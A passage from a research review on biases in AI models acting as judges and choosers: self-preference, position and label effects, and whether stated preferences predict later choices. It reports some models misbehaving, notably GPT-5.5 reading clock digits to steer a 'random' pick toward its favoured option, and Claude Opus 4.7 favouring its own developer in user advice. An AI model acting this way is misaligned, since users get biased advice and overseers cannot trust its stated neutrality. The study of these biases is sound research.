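The preference that the models shared was far larger. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time, whereas people chose them 36% of the time. The experiment would very probably have detected a five-point extra preference for a model's own text, but it could easily have missed a preference of two or three points.

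Position bias doesn't seem to have hidden a preference by models for their own text. In the runs that recorded positions, the order of the answers typically decided about 40% of the choices, which pulled the results towards an even split. Where Żatuchin could make the comparison, order decided choices about as often with a model's own text as with other models' text.

The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin declares an interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. In experiments by Awuni and colleagues, which Żatuchin cites, judges never saw their own answers but favoured those from their own model family by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

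If models share a taste, a developer can't remove it by choosing a judge unrelated to the models being ranked. A panel of judges would have the same problem, and their agreement could make the verdict look more reliable than it is.

### What a label can do

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each picked sets of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the sets had no prose style for a judge to recognise. The models then scored all the sets from 1 to 7 without knowing which model had picked each one.

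Seven of the ten judges gave their own sets a higher average score. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its sets highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the sets and the strictness of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. It fell to 0.003 when they excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. The judges still differed considerably from one another, so an average near zero doesn't rule out self-preference in a particular model.

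The researchers then told each judge that a set was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Half of these labels were false. Sets labelled as the judge's own scored 0.43 points higher, whoever had picked them, and the true source made no detectable difference. Compared with their scores for unlabelled sets, six judges gave higher scores to sets labelled as their own and lower scores to sets labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for the "own" label, GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for the "another model" label, and Llama 4 Maverick lowered scores for both.

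Panickssery and colleagues had seen a similar effect in pairwise judging. On one of their two sets of articles, swapping the labels on the summaries made GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 prefer the summary falsely labelled as their own. The labels made no clear difference on the other set or for Llama 2.

A label resembles a position, because a researcher can change it without changing the text. Two different scores for the same text can't both be right about its quality, so as a judgment of quality the label effect is an error. It could still reflect a preference about who wrote the text, separate from how good it is. But a simple preference for its own work doesn't fit all the results. When Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals, the "own" label raised the scores for novelty and excitement but lowered the score for feasibility.

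### Tests that could separate an error from a taste

If the favoured answer is better, the judge has made no error, and its choice may not reflect a taste either. The most convincing tests of whether the favoured answer is better use questions with checkable answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Żatuchin, found that when strong judges preferred their own answers, those answers were mostly correct. Guey and Bougault (2026) used a program to check whether answers followed instructions and found no self-preference in four models, though they could have missed effects of up to 13 points.

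Taste can matter more when the answers are equally good. According to Żatuchin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that on such pairs, eight of 20 judges favoured their own answers and nine favoured the other model's. If the pairs really were equal, most judges had a preference, but they were split about evenly between favouring themselves and favouring the other model. This fits better with each model having a taste in writing, which its own answers may or may not match, than with a general tendency among language models to favour themselves.

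Another test is to tell the judge to ignore the feature. Lukassen and colleagues did this for length, and padding still changed the verdicts. But they didn't run the same judges without the instruction, so we don't know whether it reduced the effect. None of the self-preference studies described here compared verdicts with and without an instruction to disregard authorship. If an effect survives the instruction, it is an error by the standard the judge was given, but it could still reflect a taste, since people often fail to set aside their real tastes when asked. If it disappears, it may only have been the judge's default reading of the word "better".

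A taste should also appear when nobody has asked the model to judge quality. Laurito and colleagues' experiment comes closest to testing this, because the models acted as assistants choosing products, papers and films. They preferred model-written text but showed no special preference for their own. Żatuchin's analysis doesn't identify which feature of the text attracted the models. None of the length studies tested whether a judge that favours long answers also chooses longer texts for other purposes.

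## Whether a model's verdicts predict its choices in other settings

If a model favours long answers as a judge and also picks the longer of two texts for its own work, the evaluation procedure is unlikely to explain the bias, because the model made the second choice outside that procedure. If the bias appears only under the judging prompt, it is hard to call it a preference.

The three views differ most in what they predict about a model's choices in other settings. If inconsistent verdicts are errors produced by the comparison procedure, the inconsistency should not appear in settings that don't use that procedure. If models have no stable preferences, even verdicts that stay the same when the options are swapped should predict later choices poorly. If models have preferences underneath the order effect, the ranking that remains after averaging over both orders should carry over to other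 settings, though the model need not favour the same position there.

Several experiments from 2026 test whether models' preferences over tasks, outcomes and values predict their choices in other settings. These experiments don't cover verdicts on other models' answers, so their results apply to pairwise judges only by analogy.

### Choosing a task and then doing it

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues had 20 models choose between two tasks and then do the one they chose. In one experiment, the options were a shorter and a longer version of the same job, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Choosing between them doesn't involve a verdict, because neither version is a better answer to a question. Most models picked the shorter version more often when the job was tedious, like sorting, than when it was creative, like inventing metaphors, even when the output was equally long.

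In another experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from Quora. The researchers made the rest by letting models write freely and having Llama 3.3 70B invent questions that might prompt such essays. Nearly every model favored these "leisure" questions. This resembles some judges' preference for familiar text, but the models may have been responding to the wording of the questions, since a model wrote the leisure questions and people wrote the others.

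The models still answered "A" or "B", and position affected their choices. Wang and colleagues randomised the order and separately estimated how much each model favoured one slot, so their task scores exclude this bias. The table gives some of these estimates as the odds of choosing the favoured slot when two options are equally attractive. The job tasks come from GDPval, a set of professional assignments.

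| Model | Quora questions | Job tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16 to 1, first | 257 to 1, first |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.5 to 1, second | 40 to 1, second |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5 to 1, second | 3 to 1, first |
| DeepSeek V3 | 9 to 1, second | about even |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.4 to 1, second | 1.6 to 1, second |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.4 to 1, second | 1.1 to 1, first |

Position bias therefore also occurs with questions other than "Which answer is better?". But Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the second slot for one kind of task and the first for another, which suggests that it has no lasting preference for either. Models that reasoned before answering had smaller biases on average, though they were also mostly the more capable models, so the reasoning may not be the cause.

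Wang and colleagues also confirmed Mazeika and colleagues' finding that more capable models choose more coherently. On the Quora questions, the correlation between capability and the rate of circular choices was −0.67. However, they counted circles on the raw choices, so position bias may have caused some of them. When they left out the models with strong position biases, the correlation weakened to −0.60 on the Quora questions. On the job tasks it was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

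They prefer the unfiltered figures because they consider a model with circular choices incoherent, whether position or a muddled set of values caused the circularity. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave, but it doesn't help decide between the three views, which requires telling the two causes apart. Their measure of how decisive the choices were, which excludes the effect of position, is better evidence. It rose with capability on both sets, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.55.

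In every version of the experiments, the model had to do the task it chose. The results therefore show stable choices among tasks, but they don't show that the prospect of doing the work influenced any of those choices.

### Working for a preferred outcome

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tests whether a model will work harder for an outcome that it ranks highly. After ranking outcomes for seven models, the researchers asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. Each pair of prompts differed only in the outcome named, which came from the top third of that model's ranking in one prompt and the bottom third in the other.

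Three other models then judged which text was better, without seeing the prize. The researchers presented each pair in both orders, both for ranking the outcomes and for judging the texts. They also changed the prompt in other ways to check that the models could write better or worse and that the judges would notice.

| Change to the prompt | Share of wins, ties excluded | Clear improvement, of 28 combinations of model and task |
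|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% | 0 |
| Strong plea for effort | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% | – |

The models did not write detectably better essays when an outcome they preferred was at stake, even when the gap between the two outcomes was larger or the models could reason before writing. Their essays were no better when 1,000 lives could be saved than in a competition with nothing at stake.

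A panel of small models judged the texts. One of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, strongly favoured the second slot when comparing news summaries. Such a bias can hide a real difference even when the panel judges each pair in both orders. More than half of the 8,400 comparisons ended in a tie. The panel readily detected the effect of the plea for effort, so it would probably have detected a large effect of the prize, but it could have missed a gain of two or three percentage points.

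Models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful, so the prize did affect their writing. The researchers had picked causes that developers probably train models to oppose, which may have produced something close to a partial refusal. The finer ranking from forced choices, however, had no effect.

This is strong evidence that such a ranking doesn't act as a motive in these tasks. Whether it is also evidence against calling the ranking a preference depends on what "preference" means. People can sincerely think one outcome is better than another without writing a better essay to bring it about, and developers train models to help regardless of the stakes.

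### Advice, refusals and "random" picks

A model's rankings predict the advice it gives much better than the effort it makes. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute took every pair among 72 potential donation recipients and asked five unnamed frontier models which of the two had the more positive impact on the world. In separate conversations, a user who had won $1,000 asked the same models which of the two to give it to. The rankings from the two sets of answers had a correlation of between 0.94 and 0.98.

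These correlations may reflect a shared belief about the charities without any preference of the model's own, since someone who believes a charity does the most good will naturally recommend it. The refusals are more interesting because all five models more often refused to advise when the pair included recipients they had ranked low, although nobody had asked them to express a view that way.

Slama and colleagues asked about each pair five times, three times in one order and twice in the other. A model that always chose the recipient listed first would have given one recipient three of the five wins. If the same recipient came first three times in both experiments, this imbalance alone could make the two rankings agree. The imbalance probably explains little of the agreement, because the pairwise rankings also correlated at 0.91 or more with rankings the models made by ordering a whole shuffled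 list at once.

When a correct answer would supposedly earn money for a recipient, the link mostly disappeared. On reading questions, two models were more accurate for recipients they preferred, but by less than one percentage point, and a third model tended the other way. Harder tasks with web search and programming tools showed no effect, though the test was too small to detect a slight one.

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) had models score 100 weekend activities in Los Angeles from 0 to 100. In new conversations, a user named two of the activities and asked the model to pick one completely at random. GPT-5.5 still favoured the activities it had scored highly, with a correlation of 0.82 between an activity's score and how often the model picked it.

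The correlation fell to 0.53 when GPT-5.5 could consult a clock that showed microseconds. The model often read the digits before deciding what they would mean, which let it reach the option it had scored higher. The correlation fell to 0.14 when the model had a tool that returned heads or tails. Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 showed no such bias at their highest reasoning setting.

A habit of picking the first option can't explain this result, because it would weaken the link with the scores. Concern for the user might explain it. Betley and colleagues also asked how good each activity would be for the user, and those scores predicted the picks almost as well as the preference scores did. For most of the models they examined, the preference scores still helped predict the picks after controlling for the user's welfare, but for Claude Opus 4.8 welfare was the better predictor. Either way, the first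 questions measured something that also influenced choices that were supposed to be random.

### Values in the abstract and in dilemmas

How researchers ask about a preference can also affect whether it appears to predict a model's choices in other settings. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models rank 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, by choosing between them in pairs. They then gave the models 3,000 dilemmas, each with two actions that served different values, and derived a second ranking from the actions the models chose.

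When the abstract questions and the dilemmas both forced a choice, the correlation between the two rankings varied widely from model to model. Allowing "equal" and "it depends" as answers to the abstract questions raised the correlation for most models, including Llama 3.1 405B, where it rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7. When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

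The first change supports the idea that forced choices mix firm preferences with arbitrary ones. Mahajan and colleagues dropped the neutral answers before making the ranking, which left only the comparisons in which a model picked a side. The second change is harder to interpret. Some models answered nearly every dilemma neutrally, leaving few choices to base a ranking on, so a correlation near zero may reflect the lack of data. It may also mean that the models have no general order of priority among these values. Khan and colleagues' neutral option had a similar effect on GPT-4o's hierarchy of countries.

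Mahajan and colleagues showed the models every pair of values in both orders, with five wordings. They don't mention swapping the order of the two actions in a dilemma. If the dilemmas tended to list actions serving a particular value first, a model with a position bias would appear to hold or reject that value.

These dilemmas are also hypothetical, and Wang and colleagues object to calling such answers revealed preferences because the model only says what it would do. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, come closer to observing behaviour. They instructed models to adopt various priorities and had them play three games in which each player's interest conflicts with the group's. Standard preference questions didn't consistently predict how the models played, but a description fitted to a model's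 play in one game helped predict its play in the others.

That description separates what a player values from how it decides. The values are weights on its own payoff, the other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The decision process includes short-sighted planning, a tendency to repeat the last move and occasional random choices. A move that looks selfish may come from poor planning. So when a model's stated preference fails to predict its behaviour, the model may lack that preference or may be bad at acting on it.

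### Order effects when the model is choosing

Models acting as choosers can be as sensitive to order as judges are. In the experiment that Żatuchin re-analysed, order typically decided about 40% of choices, but the share ranged from 8% to 84% between runs. Llama 3.1 70B chose by position on 72% of the pairs that included its own product descriptions and on 26% of those with other models' descriptions. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of pairwise judges, changed their verdicts in 35% of comparisons on average when the order was swapped. The models and materials in the two studies differ too much for the small gap between 35% and 40% to be meaningful.

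*When the Judge Acts* (2026) reports that a Qwen model selecting images picked the first one in 45% of cases, compared with 28% expected from an even spread. Its choice depended on the order of the images for 54% of prompts. Labeling the images with arbitrary codes instead of letters didn't remove the bias. On prompts where the model chose the same image in every order, its advantage over random selection was more than twice its overall advantage.

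In all these experiments, the model picked from a list, as a judge does. They don't show what a model would choose if it came across the two options separately, for instance while browsing a folder of files.

### Asking the same model to judge and to choose

Another experiment by Betley and colleagues provides the closest evidence about verdicts on answers. Two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, picked the best of four answers to each question. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to four different models and shuffled the names each time. On a set of mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the answer labelled "Claude Opus 3" 37% of the time and the one labelled "GPT-4o" 26% of the time. Codex favoured its own company's label on general questions but not on the proofs.

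Claude Opus 4.7, the model behind Claude Code, also favored Anthropic when users asked about investments or job offers, but GPT-5.4, the model behind Codex, did not favor OpenAI in those settings. The same kind of bias in verdicts therefore accompanied a wider preference in only one of the two models. Telling the agents to load only the data needed for a fair assessment removed the label bias in Claude Code but not in Codex, so a bias that an instruction can remove may still be part of a wider pattern.

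A search found no study that gives one model the same options both as a judge ("Which is better?") and as a chooser ("Which do you want?") and compares its order flips and circles in the two roles. Such an experiment would be fairly simple, and Feng and colleagues' easy and hard sets of answers would suit it. The model would judge which answer serves the user better in one role, and in the other it would pick an answer to expand into an article and then write it. The answers, labels and form of reply would stay the same in both roles, and each pair would appear several times in both orders, each time in a separate conversation.

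Researchers could then check whether the pairs that flip when their order is swapped are the same when the model judges as when it chooses. If position decided 30% of pairs in each role and the two were unrelated, it would decide 9% in both. A larger overlap wouldn't prove much by itself, since close pairs flip more often in any role. Researchers should therefore compare pairs that people rated as having a similar gap in quality. A model that favored the second position as a judge and the first as a chooser would have no general preference for either.

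Even on pairs where the verdict stays the same when the order is swapped, a model's verdicts and choices may agree simply because it picks the better text both times. Pairs that are equally accurate but differ in length or style would help to separate a preference for those features from a judgment of quality. If the model favoured the longer text as a judge but showed no preference for length when it had to work with the text, the bias would more likely come from the judging prompt.

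Circular verdicts would require the most data. If they occurred in 1% of sets of three answers, a thousand sets would yield about ten, some of them by chance. The researchers would have to repeat the comparisons in each of those sets in both orders and both roles to see whether the same circle appeared regardless of which question the model was asked.
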